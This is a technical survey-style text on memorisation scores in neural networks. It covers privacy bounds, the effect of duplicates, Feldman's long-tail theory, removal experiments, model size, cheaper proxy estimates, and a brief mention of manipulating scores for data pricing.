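mem(i) = p − q ≤ p (1 − exp(−ε)) ≤ 1 − exp(−ε)

*Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) states this limit as a theorem. The theorem improves on Feldman's bound, which is exp(ε) − 1 for pure differential privacy. Feldman's bound exceeds 1, the highest possible score, once ε is above 0.69.

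The limit can be tightened further. To reach 1 − exp(−ε), the network would have to be correct in every run that includes the example and wrong in some runs that leave it out. But the guarantee covers wrong answers too, so 1 − q can be at most exp(ε)(1 − p), which rules this out. With both conditions in force, the largest possible difference occurs at p = exp(ε)/(exp(ε) + 1) and q = 1/(exp(ε) + 1), where

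p − q = (exp(ε) − 1)/(exp(ε) + 1) = tanh(ε/2)

Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, prove that this is the exact limit, meaning that some private procedure reaches it.

| ε | 1 − exp(−ε) | Exact limit, tanh(ε/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.9993 |

At an ε of 8, the guarantee permits almost complete memorisation of any one example. A network trained with this guarantee may still memorise very little, but the theorem does not ensure that it will.

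The same limit applies to the confidence-based score, because confidence always lies between 0 and 1. It does not apply to a score based on loss. Che and colleagues describe a private procedure that produces networks with one of two confidences in the correct label. The higher confidence is more likely if the example was in the training set. As the lower confidence approaches 0, the corresponding loss grows without bound, and so does the average difference in loss between networks trained with and without the example.

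Limiting every score also limits their average, and therefore the generalisation gap. At an ε of 0.1, average training accuracy can exceed accuracy on unseen data by no more than about 5 percentage points. Feldman notes that networks trained with differential privacy have remarkably small gaps but are less accurate. On a dataset of photographed house numbers, one private method reached 82.7% test accuracy, compared with 92.8% for the same model without privacy.

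The guarantee is weaker for an example that occurs more than once. Che and colleagues calculated a limit on how much an ε-private procedure can depend on k copies of an example, comparing training sets that contain all the copies with sets that contain none. At ε = 1, the limit rises from 0.46 for one copy to 0.63 for two, 0.80 for three and 0.86 for four.

### Duplicates and near-duplicates

More basically, the score can miss memorisation when a dataset contains copies. Suppose there are two identical pictures of a hairless cat, and a network classifies them correctly only if it trained on at least one. Leaving out either picture doesn't change the network's answer, because the other is still in the training set, so both have a score of 0.

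The subsampling estimator partly corrects for this by accident. When a random 70% subset leaves out one of the two pictures, it also leaves out the other about 30% of the time, so each gets an estimated score of 0.3. With three copies, the estimate drops to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured the problem in a language model. They took 1,000 ordinary question-answer pairs and added 100 further questions with five versions of the answer each, the true one and four with one token replaced at random. They then fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, 1,000 separate times, each time on a random half of the 1,500 records. They scored each record by its average loss when it was left out minus its average loss when it was included. To see how much of an answer the model could reproduce, they gave it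 the question and compared its output with the true answer using BLEU, a measure of text overlap that runs from 0 to 1.

| | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation score (loss, in nats) | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| Overlap of output with the true answer (BLEU) | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

Records with near-duplicates scored about a third as high as unique records, even though the model's output overlapped with their answers five times as much. The greater overlap is unsurprising, because the model had trained on several versions of the same text. When a record was left out, at least one of its four near-duplicates was still in the training data for about 15 out of 16 models.

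The last row of the table suggests a remedy. The same 1,000 models can be used to measure how much each record lowers the loss on every other record, which Meeus and colleagues call its influence. A unique record is influenced mostly by itself, while a record with near-duplicates is influenced about equally by several records. Meeus and colleagues looked for near-duplicates this way in a sample of 20,000 CIFAR-10 images. In the clearest case, an image had an influence of 0.6680 on itself, and a nearly identical photograph had an influence of 0.6681 on it.

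Becker and colleagues take the duplicate problem as a sign that the score measures something other than memorisation. They argue that leaving an image out is like using it as a validation set of one, so the score measures how well the network generalises to that image from the rest, or how unusual the image is. They propose instead to give every training image an additional, random label and add a small output layer that learns to predict it from the network's internal features. Only this layer learns from the random labels, so the rest of the network trains as usual. Because a random label is unrelated to the image's content, the layer can predict it only if the features identify individual images. On CIFAR-100, an image's accuracy on this test had a correlation of just 0.08 with its memorisation score. Noise cannot explain such a low correlation, because repeated runs of the random-label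 test agreed with each other at about 0.9.

A network's features can distinguish one typical cat from all the others even if the network would have called it a cat without training on it. The random-label test can detect this stored detail, but Feldman's score does not measure it because it makes no difference to the network's answer. Feldman's score is more relevant for explaining why a network does better on its training data, provided that the dataset has few duplicates or that the researcher removes each group of duplicates together.

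### Dependence on the dataset and the training procedure

If someone deletes one of the two hairless cats from the dataset, the score of the other rises from 0 to 1, although its picture and label haven't changed. The subtitle of *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) is "Memorization is Relative", and this applies to more than duplicates. Adding or removing any similar picture can change how well a network classifies a given picture when trained without it. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* found that the distribution of scores varies with the number of classes and the type of network, and that scores also depend on the number of training examples. A statement such as "this photograph has a memorisation score of 0.6" is therefore incomplete unless it names the dataset.

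When an example can recur, as a common sentence can, "without the example" can mean several things. Che and colleagues compare three versions: removing the example, replacing it with a fresh draw, and comparing random datasets that happen to contain it with others that don't. These give almost the same result for rare examples, but they differ when the exact example appears about once per dataset on average. In that case, 58% of the random datasets that contain the example contain it only once. If a researcher instead inserts a copy into a random dataset, there is a 37% chance that it is the only one, so inserting the example more often involves extra copies.

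The score is also a property of a training procedure, not of any single network. Suppose one procedure ignores its data and always produces the same network, which is right about example i. The score of i is then 0, because leaving i out changes nothing. A second procedure produces that network when i is in the training set and one that gets i wrong when it is not, so the score is 1. When the training set includes i, both procedures produce the same network, so inspecting it cannot reveal which score is correct. Che and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that no method with only query access to one released model can reliably estimate the score for every procedure.

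Researchers who want scores for a particular model must therefore train other models for comparison or accept an approximation that works for ordinary training procedures. Confidence alone is a poor approximation. In *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential*, Torkamani, Gouk and Sarkar (2026) trained one ResNet-50 on all of CIFAR-100 until it classified every training image correctly. They used its top probability for each image to look for the 500 images with the highest scores in Feldman and Zhang's data, and found 19. With a geometric measure based on how close an image's logits are to those of other images in its class, they found 88.

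## Why networks memorise rare and mislabelled examples

The images with the highest memorisation scores are mostly atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. Wrong labels seem to contain nothing useful for a network to learn, so it is not obvious why training procedures that produce accurate networks also make them fit these labels. Much of the research on this question goes back to an experiment in which all the labels were random.

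### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and kept those labels fixed throughout training. They then trained several standard networks with the same settings they had used for the true labels. These are their results without data augmentation or weight decay:

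| Network | True labels: training accuracy | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 100% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |

With random labels, the other images carry no information about a left-out image's label, so a network will predict it correctly only by chance, 10% of the time. The average memorisation score is therefore about 0.90. With the true labels, the Inception network had a gap of 14 points, so its average score was about 0.14. The two Inception runs used the same images, number of weights and training procedure, so the difference comes entirely from the labels.

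Zhang and colleagues found that networks took only a little longer to fit random labels than true ones, and could fit images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, a larger network reached 95.2% training accuracy on more than a million random labels from a thousand classes. When they randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, training accuracy stayed at 100%, but test accuracy fell steadily as the share of random labels grew. The networks learned the patterns in the remaining correct labels while memorising the wrong ones.

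These results rule out a traditional explanation of why networks generalise, which is that they are too limited to fit noise. One measure of this limit is Rademacher complexity. For a problem with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, it is

R = average over random labels σ of the largest value of (1/n)(σ₁h(x₁) + … + σₙh(xₙ))

where h ranges over all the functions the network can learn. R is close to 1 if the network can fit almost any labelling of the n training examples. Standard theorems limit the generalisation gap to roughly a multiple of R, so an R near 1 allows a gap of any size. Uniform stability, another traditional measure, is the most that replacing one training example can change the loss on any example. It does not depend on the actual labels either, so it cannot distinguish the network with 86% test accuracy from the one that guesses.

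Regularisation (any technique that discourages overfitting) did not explain the results either. The Inception network generalised well without it, and the ImageNet network still fitted about 90% of the random labels when trained with weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off units. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a philosophical analysis, similarly concludes that deep networks are not restricted to simple functions, even after allowing for how they are trained, yet generalise well on natural data.

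### Patterns before noise

The random-label experiments show that networks can memorise a whole dataset, but not that they do so when the labels are real. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a small network for one epoch from each of 100 random starting points, using either real data or random-noise inputs, and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the network got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. With noise, error rates varied between examples no more than chance would predict. If the network had been memorising the real examples one by one, they should also have been about equally hard.

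They also replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels with random ones. Validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy became high, then fell as the network fitted the random labels. This order makes sense because thousands of images push the weights towards a shared pattern, whereas only one image pushes them towards its random label.

Arpit and colleagues then tested whether regularisation could limit how well networks fit noise. They trained networks with different kinds and strengths of regularisation, some on random labels and others on real ones. Dropout worked best, greatly reducing how well networks fitted random labels in the time available, with little loss of validation accuracy on real data.

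Feldman disputes that this shows networks can learn well without memorising. With real labels, almost all the regularised networks still reached nearly perfect training accuracy, while their test accuracy was at most 78%, so they must have memorised many labels. Only two techniques, both of which corrupt the input images, lowered training accuracy to about 97%. With these two, networks that were worse at fitting random labels also had lower test accuracy.

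Later work has kept the finding that networks fit shared patterns first, but it suggests that fitting noise involves more than storing examples. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that networks trained on random labels still learn about the structure of the images. Training on random labels first can help a network learn a later task, although it can also hurt.

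Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks from different starting weights on the same random CIFAR-10 labels. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On unseen images, each network's prediction for each image became increasingly concentrated on a single class, but the class differed between networks, and accuracy stayed near chance. Networks trained on the true labels mostly agreed on unseen images too. A network that has memorised random labels can therefore be very confident on new images, even though its predictions depend on its random starting weights.

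Attri and Guth also found that networks needed fewer passes over the data (epochs) to fit a larger set of random labels. One of their networks took about 59 epochs to reach 95% training accuracy on 3,125 images, but only about 36 on 50,000, according to their fitted curve. Arpit and colleagues had found that larger sets took longer to fit, but they used a different kind of network and noise inputs. Changing the batch size and learning rate can also weaken or reverse the effect, and nobody has yet identified the mechanism.

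### The long-tail argument

The fact that networks can memorise does not explain why the most accurate training procedures make them do it. Feldman's explanation, the long-tail theory, has four premises:

1. Each class consists of many subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for example, differ in species, viewpoint and background. A few subpopulations are common, but a long tail of rare ones makes up a substantial share of the data.
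2. A training set therefore contains many subpopulations that are represented by only one example.
3. A network does badly on a subpopulation until it fits an example from it. Fitting one example also improves its answers on others of the same kind.
4. A lone example may come from a rare subpopulation that will appear again in the test data, or it may be an outlier that will never recur. The network cannot tell which.

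If all four premises hold, the best strategy is to fit every lone example, including those that turn out to be useless.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a network has 10,000 training images. Common subpopulations make up 60% of the data, and the network always classifies them correctly. Another 20% comes from 2,000 rare subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in 10,000. The remaining 20%, or about 2,000 training images, consists of oddities that never recur. Each rare subpopulation has a 37% chance of appearing exactly once, so about 736 of them will. Only about 27% of the 2,736 lone images are therefore useful to memorise for classifying new images.

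Assume that the network classifies a rare subpopulation correctly if it has fitted at least one example from it, and otherwise gets it wrong.

| Strategy | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit every image | 100% | 72.6% | 27.4 points |
| Refuse to fit lone images | 72.6% | 65.3% | 7.4 points |

A network that does not fit the lone images has a generalisation gap 20 points smaller than one that does, but its test accuracy is 7.4 points lower. Choosing the network with the smaller gap would therefore mean choosing the less accurate one.

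Feldman proves a general version of this in an idealised model where a learner knows the overall spread of frequencies but not which subpopulations are rare. If the labels are correct,

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of lone examples the learner gets wrong)

where

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation, and τ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once among n examples. In the invented case, τ is about 0.27/n. In a Zipf distribution, the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, τ is then about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. If there are ten balanced classes, a learner that just guesses the labels of these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage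 points above the lowest achievable rate of 15%.

The argument extends to mislabelled examples. If some labels are wrong, the expected increase in error from not fitting a lone example is multiplied by the difference between the probability that its label is right and the probability of the most likely alternative. With two classes and a 10% chance that the label is wrong, the increase is still 80% of what it would be with perfect labels. If a rare bird has the wrong label, a learner has no better evidence, so fitting the label is still the best choice.

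A typical cat image labelled "truck" is different, because thousands of other cat images show that the label is wrong. The theory gives no reason to fit this label, and fitting it can be harmful, but networks usually fit such labels anyway. Feldman's explanation is that most benchmark datasets contain few errors, mainly on atypical images, so developers who tune for test accuracy end up with training procedures that fit almost every label.

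The conclusion depends on some subpopulations having frequencies near 1/n. If each is instead either common or vanishingly rare, not fitting lone examples barely reduces accuracy. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* treats the fourth premise as an assumption, along with a low rate of label errors. A real image may also contain signs that it is an outlier. A blank photograph labelled "bobsled" is unlikely to help classify other bobsleds, and a good learner might be able to detect this.

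Memorising a training image improves test accuracy only if it also changes the network's answers on similar images, because exactly the same pixels almost never recur. Feldman points out that anyone could alter a network to give wrong answers on its exact training images without changing its accuracy on new ones. Feldman argues that in ordinary networks, memorising an example does change the answers on similar images, but does not prove this for deep networks.

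*Datamodels* (2022) reports a proof by Brown and colleagues that, for some natural distributions, near-optimal accuracy requires memorising much of the training data, including details irrelevant to the task. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can also help a network handle new combinations of features.

### Testing the theory by removing examples

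Feldman and Zhang tested the theory by deleting memorised images and retraining. Removing the 32% of ImageNet training images with memorisation scores of 0.3 or more lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for a random set of the same size. If the memorised images had been mostly useless outliers and errors, removing them should have lowered accuracy less than removing a random set. The comparison understates the difference, because about a third of the images in a random set also have high scores.

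More specifically, the theory predicts that many memorised images should each help networks classify particular test images. To check this, Feldman and Zhang estimated the influence of each training image on each test image, which is how much more often networks classify the test image correctly when the training image is in the training set. They selected pairs from the same class where the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

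| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Different test images in those pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images that depend on a single training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

They then trained 100 networks on all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images and 100 without the training images in the pairs, of which there were at most 1,015. Removing these images lowered average test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. So almost all the benefit of these training images was on the few test images selected using the influence estimates. This is stronger evidence for the theory than the ImageNet removal test, which could not show where the accuracy was lost.

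### Objections to the removal tests

The thresholds affect the counts. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* calls the 0.25 threshold "rather arbitrary", though its trends were broadly the same at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The influence threshold matters more, because Feldman and Zhang searched a huge number of possible pairs, and some will exceed the threshold by chance. They chose 0.15 after comparing two separate sets of 2,000 CIFAR-100 networks. The two sets produced 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of the pairs from each also appeared in the other.

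Near-duplicates are a more serious problem for the theory. Influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-identical images or photographs taken together. A conference reviewer of Feldman and Zhang's paper argued that a true outlier in the training set should rarely have a match in the test set, so the theory might seem to work only because the random split had divided near-duplicates between the two sets. This probably explains the pairs with the strongest influence, but more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs showed similar-looking subjects from different sets of photographs, as the theory predicts.

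The same reviewer pointed out that a network can depend on a small group of similar examples just as it can on a single one. The memorisation score would miss this, as it does with duplicates. Feldman's theorem includes a cost for failing to fit examples that appear two or more times, so this objection applies more to the measurements than to the theory.

The removal tests also cannot show whether the benefit requires memorisation or only more data of the right kind. Deleting an image removes its label and everything else the network could have learned from it, including useful visual features. If the training set contained twenty more pictures of the same kind of bobsled, the network could learn to recognise that kind without relying on any one picture. Each picture's memorisation score would then be low, but the benefit would remain. The theory implies only that memorisation is necessary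 with the data available. Collecting more data turns some lone examples into small groups, although it also brings in new lone examples if the tail is long enough.

Removing difficult examples does not always reduce accuracy. When Oh and colleagues removed the hardest 5% of training tiles from their infrared tumour images, test accuracy rose by 2.36 points, while for ordinary stained tissue it changed little. They attribute the rise to the loss of misleading patterns that many tiles shared. The evidence is weak, because the margin of error on the infrared networks' test accuracy was about 5 points. They also chose the tiles by a mixture of difficulty measures instead of the memorisation score. Still, the result suggests that the benefit Feldman and Zhang found in everyday photographs may not carry over to every kind of data.

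The theory has some support outside image classification. Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023), in *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, cite two studies that confirmed it on language datasets. Image generators seem to behave differently. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports that they tend to memorise typical images. The two results do not contradict each other, because a generator memorises an image by learning to reproduce it, while a classifier only has to learn its label.

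### Model size

Larger networks do not always memorise more on average, even though they have more room to store individual examples. Lukasik and colleagues tested this with Feldman and Zhang's estimator, training 400 networks of each size. On CIFAR-100, the average memorisation score rose from an 8-layer ResNet to a 20-layer one, then fell slightly as depth increased to 110 layers. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, its accuracy on them can barely rise. Accuracy on left-out images kept improving with depth, so the difference between the two, which the score measures, shrank. On ImageNet, the networks never reached 100% training accuracy, and the average score rose with size throughout.

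The averages combine opposite trends across images. In larger networks, more images had scores near 0 and more had scores near 1. Counting changes smaller than 0.1 as no change, Lukasik and colleagues found that scores on CIFAR-100 stayed constant for 39.5% of images, rose with size for 29.8%, rose and then fell for 18.7%, and fell for 10.5%. They write in their abstract that memorisation decreased for most examples, but these counts do not support that claim. The counts are rough, because each image was left out of the training data for only about 120 networks of each size, and chance can shift a score by about 0.05.

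The images whose memorisation scores rose with network size were often mislabelled or showed more than one thing, such as a sunflower with a bee on it. A larger network is better at recognising what is in such a picture, so it may be less likely to predict the dataset's label if it hasn't trained on that picture. If it has, it still has enough capacity to fit the label.

Results suggest that larger language models memorise more. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) found that, after fine-tuning, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model had memorised 93–95% of the sequences memorised by the 0.5-billion-parameter model, and many others. *TRAP* (2026) attributes one of the apparent exceptions to the learning rate. In that comparison, a 1-billion-parameter model appeared to memorise less than a 70-million-parameter model, but it was trained at a tenth of the learning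 rate.

Lukasik and colleagues also found that distillation reduced memorisation while improving test accuracy. In distillation, a small "student" network learns to match the logits of a larger "teacher" instead of learning directly from the labels. With a 110-layer teacher, students had lower training accuracy and higher test accuracy than networks of the same size trained on the labels. Their memorisation scores fell most on the images that ordinary networks memorised most. For a 32-layer student, 97% of the images whose scores fell were ones that larger networks memorise more than smaller ones do. Such images are often ambiguous or mislabelled.

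This challenges the premise that a learner cannot tell useful lone examples from useless ones. The teacher trained on the same images as the student, so distillation added no new data. Presumably the teacher's logits for a doubtful image also reflect how much the image resembles other classes, so training on them pushes the student less strongly towards the label. Feldman's theorem still holds, because it compares a learner with the best possible one, and an ordinary small network falls well short of that. Such a network can become more accurate while memorising less, particularly if it stops fitting wrong labels.

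## Cheaper estimates of which examples are memorised

Computing a set of memorisation scores takes hundreds or thousands of training runs. Few researchers have the computing power for this, so most use a proxy, a measurement that needs less computation and should rank examples in about the same order. Researchers usually check a proxy with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two rankings of the same examples. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

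Feldman and Zhang tried an obvious shortcut, which was to train one network on a whole dataset, freeze all but its last layer, and retrain that layer on many random subsets. The resulting scores failed completely to identify memorised examples. This makes sense because the frozen layers had already trained on every image, including those left out of the subsets.

### The consistency score

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed the consistency score in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*. It measures how often networks classify an example correctly when they did not train on it. They drew random subsets containing between 10% and 90% of the training images, trained 2,000 networks at each subset size, and recorded how often these networks classified each left-out image correctly. They then averaged the results over the subset sizes to get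 one score per image. An ordinary chair scores high because even a small subset contains many similar chairs, while an iron throne scores low.

At a single subset size, the consistency score is the second term of Feldman and Zhang's estimate:

estimated memorisation score of i = accuracy on i when trained on it − consistency score of i

If networks always fit the examples they train on, the first term of the memorisation score is 1. The memorisation score is then one minus the consistency score, so the two scores rank examples in exactly opposite orders. For the rare cat in the earlier invented example, the memorisation score was 0.98 − 0.35 = 0.63, and one minus the consistency score is 0.65.

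The consistency score takes even more training runs than the memorisation score, so it is mainly useful as a standard for testing proxies that need less computation. It also does not distinguish rare images from mislabelled ones. When Jiang and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, accuracy improved at first, then fell once they had removed about 10,000. The lowest-scoring images were mostly mislabelled, and the next lowest were mostly rare but correctly labelled.

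### Records from a single training run

Learning-event proxies need only one network. After each epoch, the researcher records a quantity for every training image, then averages it over all epochs. This quantity can be the network's confidence, top probability, correctness (1 or 0) or entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. Each average should reflect how early the network learns an image. The network tends to learn unusual images later because updates on other images help less with them. On CIFAR-10, Jiang and colleagues found a rank correlation of about 0.9 between average confidence and the consistency score.

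*Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning* (Zhao and Triantafillou, 2024) compared several proxies with the memorisation score. The table gives the absolute value of each rank correlation and the extra computing time.

| Proxy | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | Minutes (CIFAR-100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.80 | 0.91 | 8.5 |
| Average top probability | 0.76 | 0.87 | 9.1 |
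| Average correctness | 0.71 | 0.89 | 7.4 |
| Average entropy | 0.75 | 0.80 | 12.2 |
| Input-loss curvature | 0.69 | 0.70 | 252 |
| Holdout retraining | 0.67 | 0.62 | 3.5 |

Computing the full memorisation scores for CIFAR-100 takes nearly eight months of computing time, by one estimate. Holdout retraining is the only proxy in the table that needs no records from training. It fine-tunes the finished network on unseen images and measures how much its predictions for each training image change.

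*Towards Memorization Estimation* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, 2025) adds up an image's loss over training instead of averaging its confidence. The paper reports Pearson correlations, which measure how close a relationship is to a straight line. On CIFAR-100, with an Inception network, the correlation with the memorisation score was 0.79 for cumulative loss and 0.17 for the loss at the end of training. *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients*, a later paper also by Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, adds up the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This method can stop early, which makes it about ten times faster than cumulative loss.

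Another proxy is the number of forgetting events, the times a network goes from classifying an image correctly to getting it wrong. The count should be high for images whose labels the network keeps forgetting as it trains on others. In Jiang and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, the count's rank correlation with the consistency score was slightly below that of average confidence and took more epochs to peak. Ravikumar and colleagues found a Pearson correlation with the memorisation score of 0.59 on CIFAR-100 but only 0.04 on ImageNet, where they used a ResNet-50. The count also can't distinguish an image the network learns at once from one it never learns, because it is zero for both.

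### Two images with the same final confidence

Suppose a network trains for 100 epochs on ten classes. It classifies image A correctly from epoch 2 onwards, and image B only from epoch 80. For simplicity, assume its confidence on each image is 0.10 until it gets the image right and 0.99 from then on.

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Final confidence | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Average confidence | 0.98 | 0.29 |
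| Average correctness | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Cumulative loss, one reading per epoch (nats) | 3.3 | 182 |
| Forgetting events | 0 | 0 |

Final confidence does not distinguish the two images. Judged by average confidence, average correctness or cumulative loss, B is far more likely to be memorised. The forgetting count is the same for both because the network never misclassifies either image after learning it, though in practice an image learned this late would probably switch between correct and incorrect a few times. The consistency score requires other networks, but we expect it to be lower for B.

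In real training, it can be hard to say when a network learned an image. Ravikumar and colleagues plotted the loss for ImageNet pictures of peacocks. On easy ones it dropped quickly and stayed low, but on hard ones it stayed high for much longer and fluctuated. They also deliberately mislabelled some CIFAR-10 images and used the AUC to measure how well each proxy found them. The AUC is the probability that the proxy ranks a random mislabelled image above a random correctly labelled one. The first epoch at which the network predicted the given label had an AUC of about 0.5, which is no better than chance, while cumulative loss had an AUC above 0.98.

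### Prediction depth and input curvature

Prediction depth uses a trained network's layers instead of its training epochs. At each layer, a simple classifier predicts an image's label from the training images with the most similar activations. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which all these predictions match the network's final output. It should track how much processing an image needs, so B would probably have a greater depth than A. Jiang and colleagues cite a related finding that the images a network learns first are ones that shallower networks can also learn. Zhao and Triantafillou did not include prediction depth in their comparison, so it has no rank correlation comparable with those in the table.

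Input-loss curvature measures how sharply the loss bends when the pixels change slightly. (Curvature with respect to the weights is a separate measure.) If a network has fitted an image's label against the pattern of the images around it, the loss should rise steeply nearby. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, estimate the curvature at an image x, up to a constant factor, as the average of

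‖g(x + hv) − g(x)‖²

over several random patterns v and over all the epochs. Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, h is a small step, and v adds 1 or −1 to each pixel before scaling by h.

Using a ResNet-18, Garg and colleagues report a cosine similarity between curvature and the memorisation score of 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. These figures don't necessarily show a closer match than the rank correlation of about 0.7, because cosine similarity can be high for any two lists of positive numbers. For the 5,000 most memorised CIFAR-100 images, Ravikumar and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.87 but a Pearson correlation of just 0.16.

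Curvature can reveal duplicate images with different labels, which the memorisation score tends to miss. When Garg and colleagues trained without weight decay, 36 of the 60 CIFAR-100 images with the highest curvature belonged to such pairs, with labels such as "girl" and "baby". If two images are identical, a network can match only one of the labels, so their memorisation scores cannot average more than 0.5.

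In image generators, curvature is more informative about the whole model than about single images. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models, which turn noise into pictures step by step, on between 128 and 10,240 images. They counted a generated picture as a copy if it was much closer to one training image than to any other. On a dataset of faces, average curvature was similar for training and validation images until copying accelerated, and then began to diverge. In their ImageNet models, validation loss kept falling throughout, so it could not be used as a warning of memorisation.

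The results were weaker for individual images. Copied images had higher curvature than others when copying began, but once a model was reproducing every training face, an image's curvature did not predict how often the model copied it. Sule and colleagues therefore define a memorisation score for generators, based on how much training on an image raises a model's chance of producing it. They prove a limit on this score that depends on curvature, but the curvature must be measured on a model trained without the image. Applying the limit to a particular image therefore requires the retraining that a proxy is meant to avoid.

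### Coverage by other training images

The geometric measure from Torkamani and colleagues needs only the logits of one finished network. It asks how well the other training images in a class surround a given image. For an image z and a set of images X, they define the magnitude potential as the sum over all x in X of

w(x) exp(−t d(z, x))

where d is the distance between the logits of two images and t sets how quickly influence fades with distance. The weights w(x) make the potential exactly 1 at every member of X, which stops a dense cluster from dominating the sum. The potential is close to 1 if X covers z well and close to 0 if z is far from all of X. The final measure is the potential from z's own class divided by the potential from all classes, with z itself left out. A low ratio suggests memorisation.

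In their ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, the rank correlation between this ratio and the memorisation score was −0.763, compared with −0.507 for final top probability. The −0.763 came from the best of five values of t, and the weakest correlation was −0.620. Average confidence over training did even better in Zhao and Triantafillou's test on the same dataset and type of network, but it requires training records that are unavailable for most published models.

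An estimate can have a fairly high rank correlation and still do poorly on the most memorised images. The ratio correctly identifies 88 of the 500 most memorised images, which is far more than the 5 or so expected by chance but still fewer than one in five.

*Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* tries to predict, before fine-tuning starts, which sequences a language model will memorise. Its classifier had an AUC between 0.81 and 1.0, depending on the dataset and model size. Larger models memorised a larger share of the 1% of sequences that the classifier ranked as riskiest, mainly because they memorised more sequences in total.

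### Difficulty and dependence

Proxies mostly measure how difficult an example is, while the memorisation score measures how much the network's answer depends on having trained on it. The two usually agree when a network fits all its training data, because it then has to memorise whatever it could not have predicted. When the network does not fit all the data, they can give different results. For example, an image that the network gets wrong in every epoch has a low average confidence and a high cumulative loss, but its memorisation score is 0 because training on it made no difference.

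Duplicates cause a similar problem. If a network learns two identical pictures of a hairless cat only at epoch 80, the learning-event proxies would rank both as memorised, although each has a memorisation score of 0. The proxies may be more useful than the score here, since the network does depend on the pair. But they would have much the same values if the network had learned a difficult pattern late from a hundred different pictures, without depending on any one of them. Some measures can even be calculated for images outside the training set, which the network cannot have memorised. Torkamani and colleagues, for example, calculate their ratio for validation images.

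Learning speed also depends on the optimiser. Jiang and colleagues found that with ordinary gradient descent, the model barely learned the images with the lowest consistency scores while the learning rate was high. With Adam, a close relative of AdamW, it learned easy and hard images at more similar speeds.

The published correlations may also overstate how well the proxies measure memorisation, because most of them compare the proxies with Feldman and Zhang's subsampled estimates, not with the original leave-one-out score. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* calculated the leave-one-out score for 150 random CIFAR-100 images. The subsampled estimates had a rank correlation of 0.71 with it, and the other proxies in that comparison had much lower correlations. A proxy based on how late the network learns an image had a correlation of 0.83 with the subsampled estimates.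 Noise in the leave-one-out scores would lower all the correlations with them, so 0.71 may understate how accurate the subsampled estimates are.

### Manipulated scores

Some researchers have proposed using memorisation scores to price training data, because they think memorised examples contribute most to a model. This would give sellers a reason to inflate the scores. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) tested several ways to do so by altering images while keeping their labels. The most effective method treats an image as a matrix of pixel values, replaces it with its pseudoinverse (a generalised form of the matrix inverse) and rescales the result to the normal range of pixel values. The seller does not need to know about the rest of the dataset.

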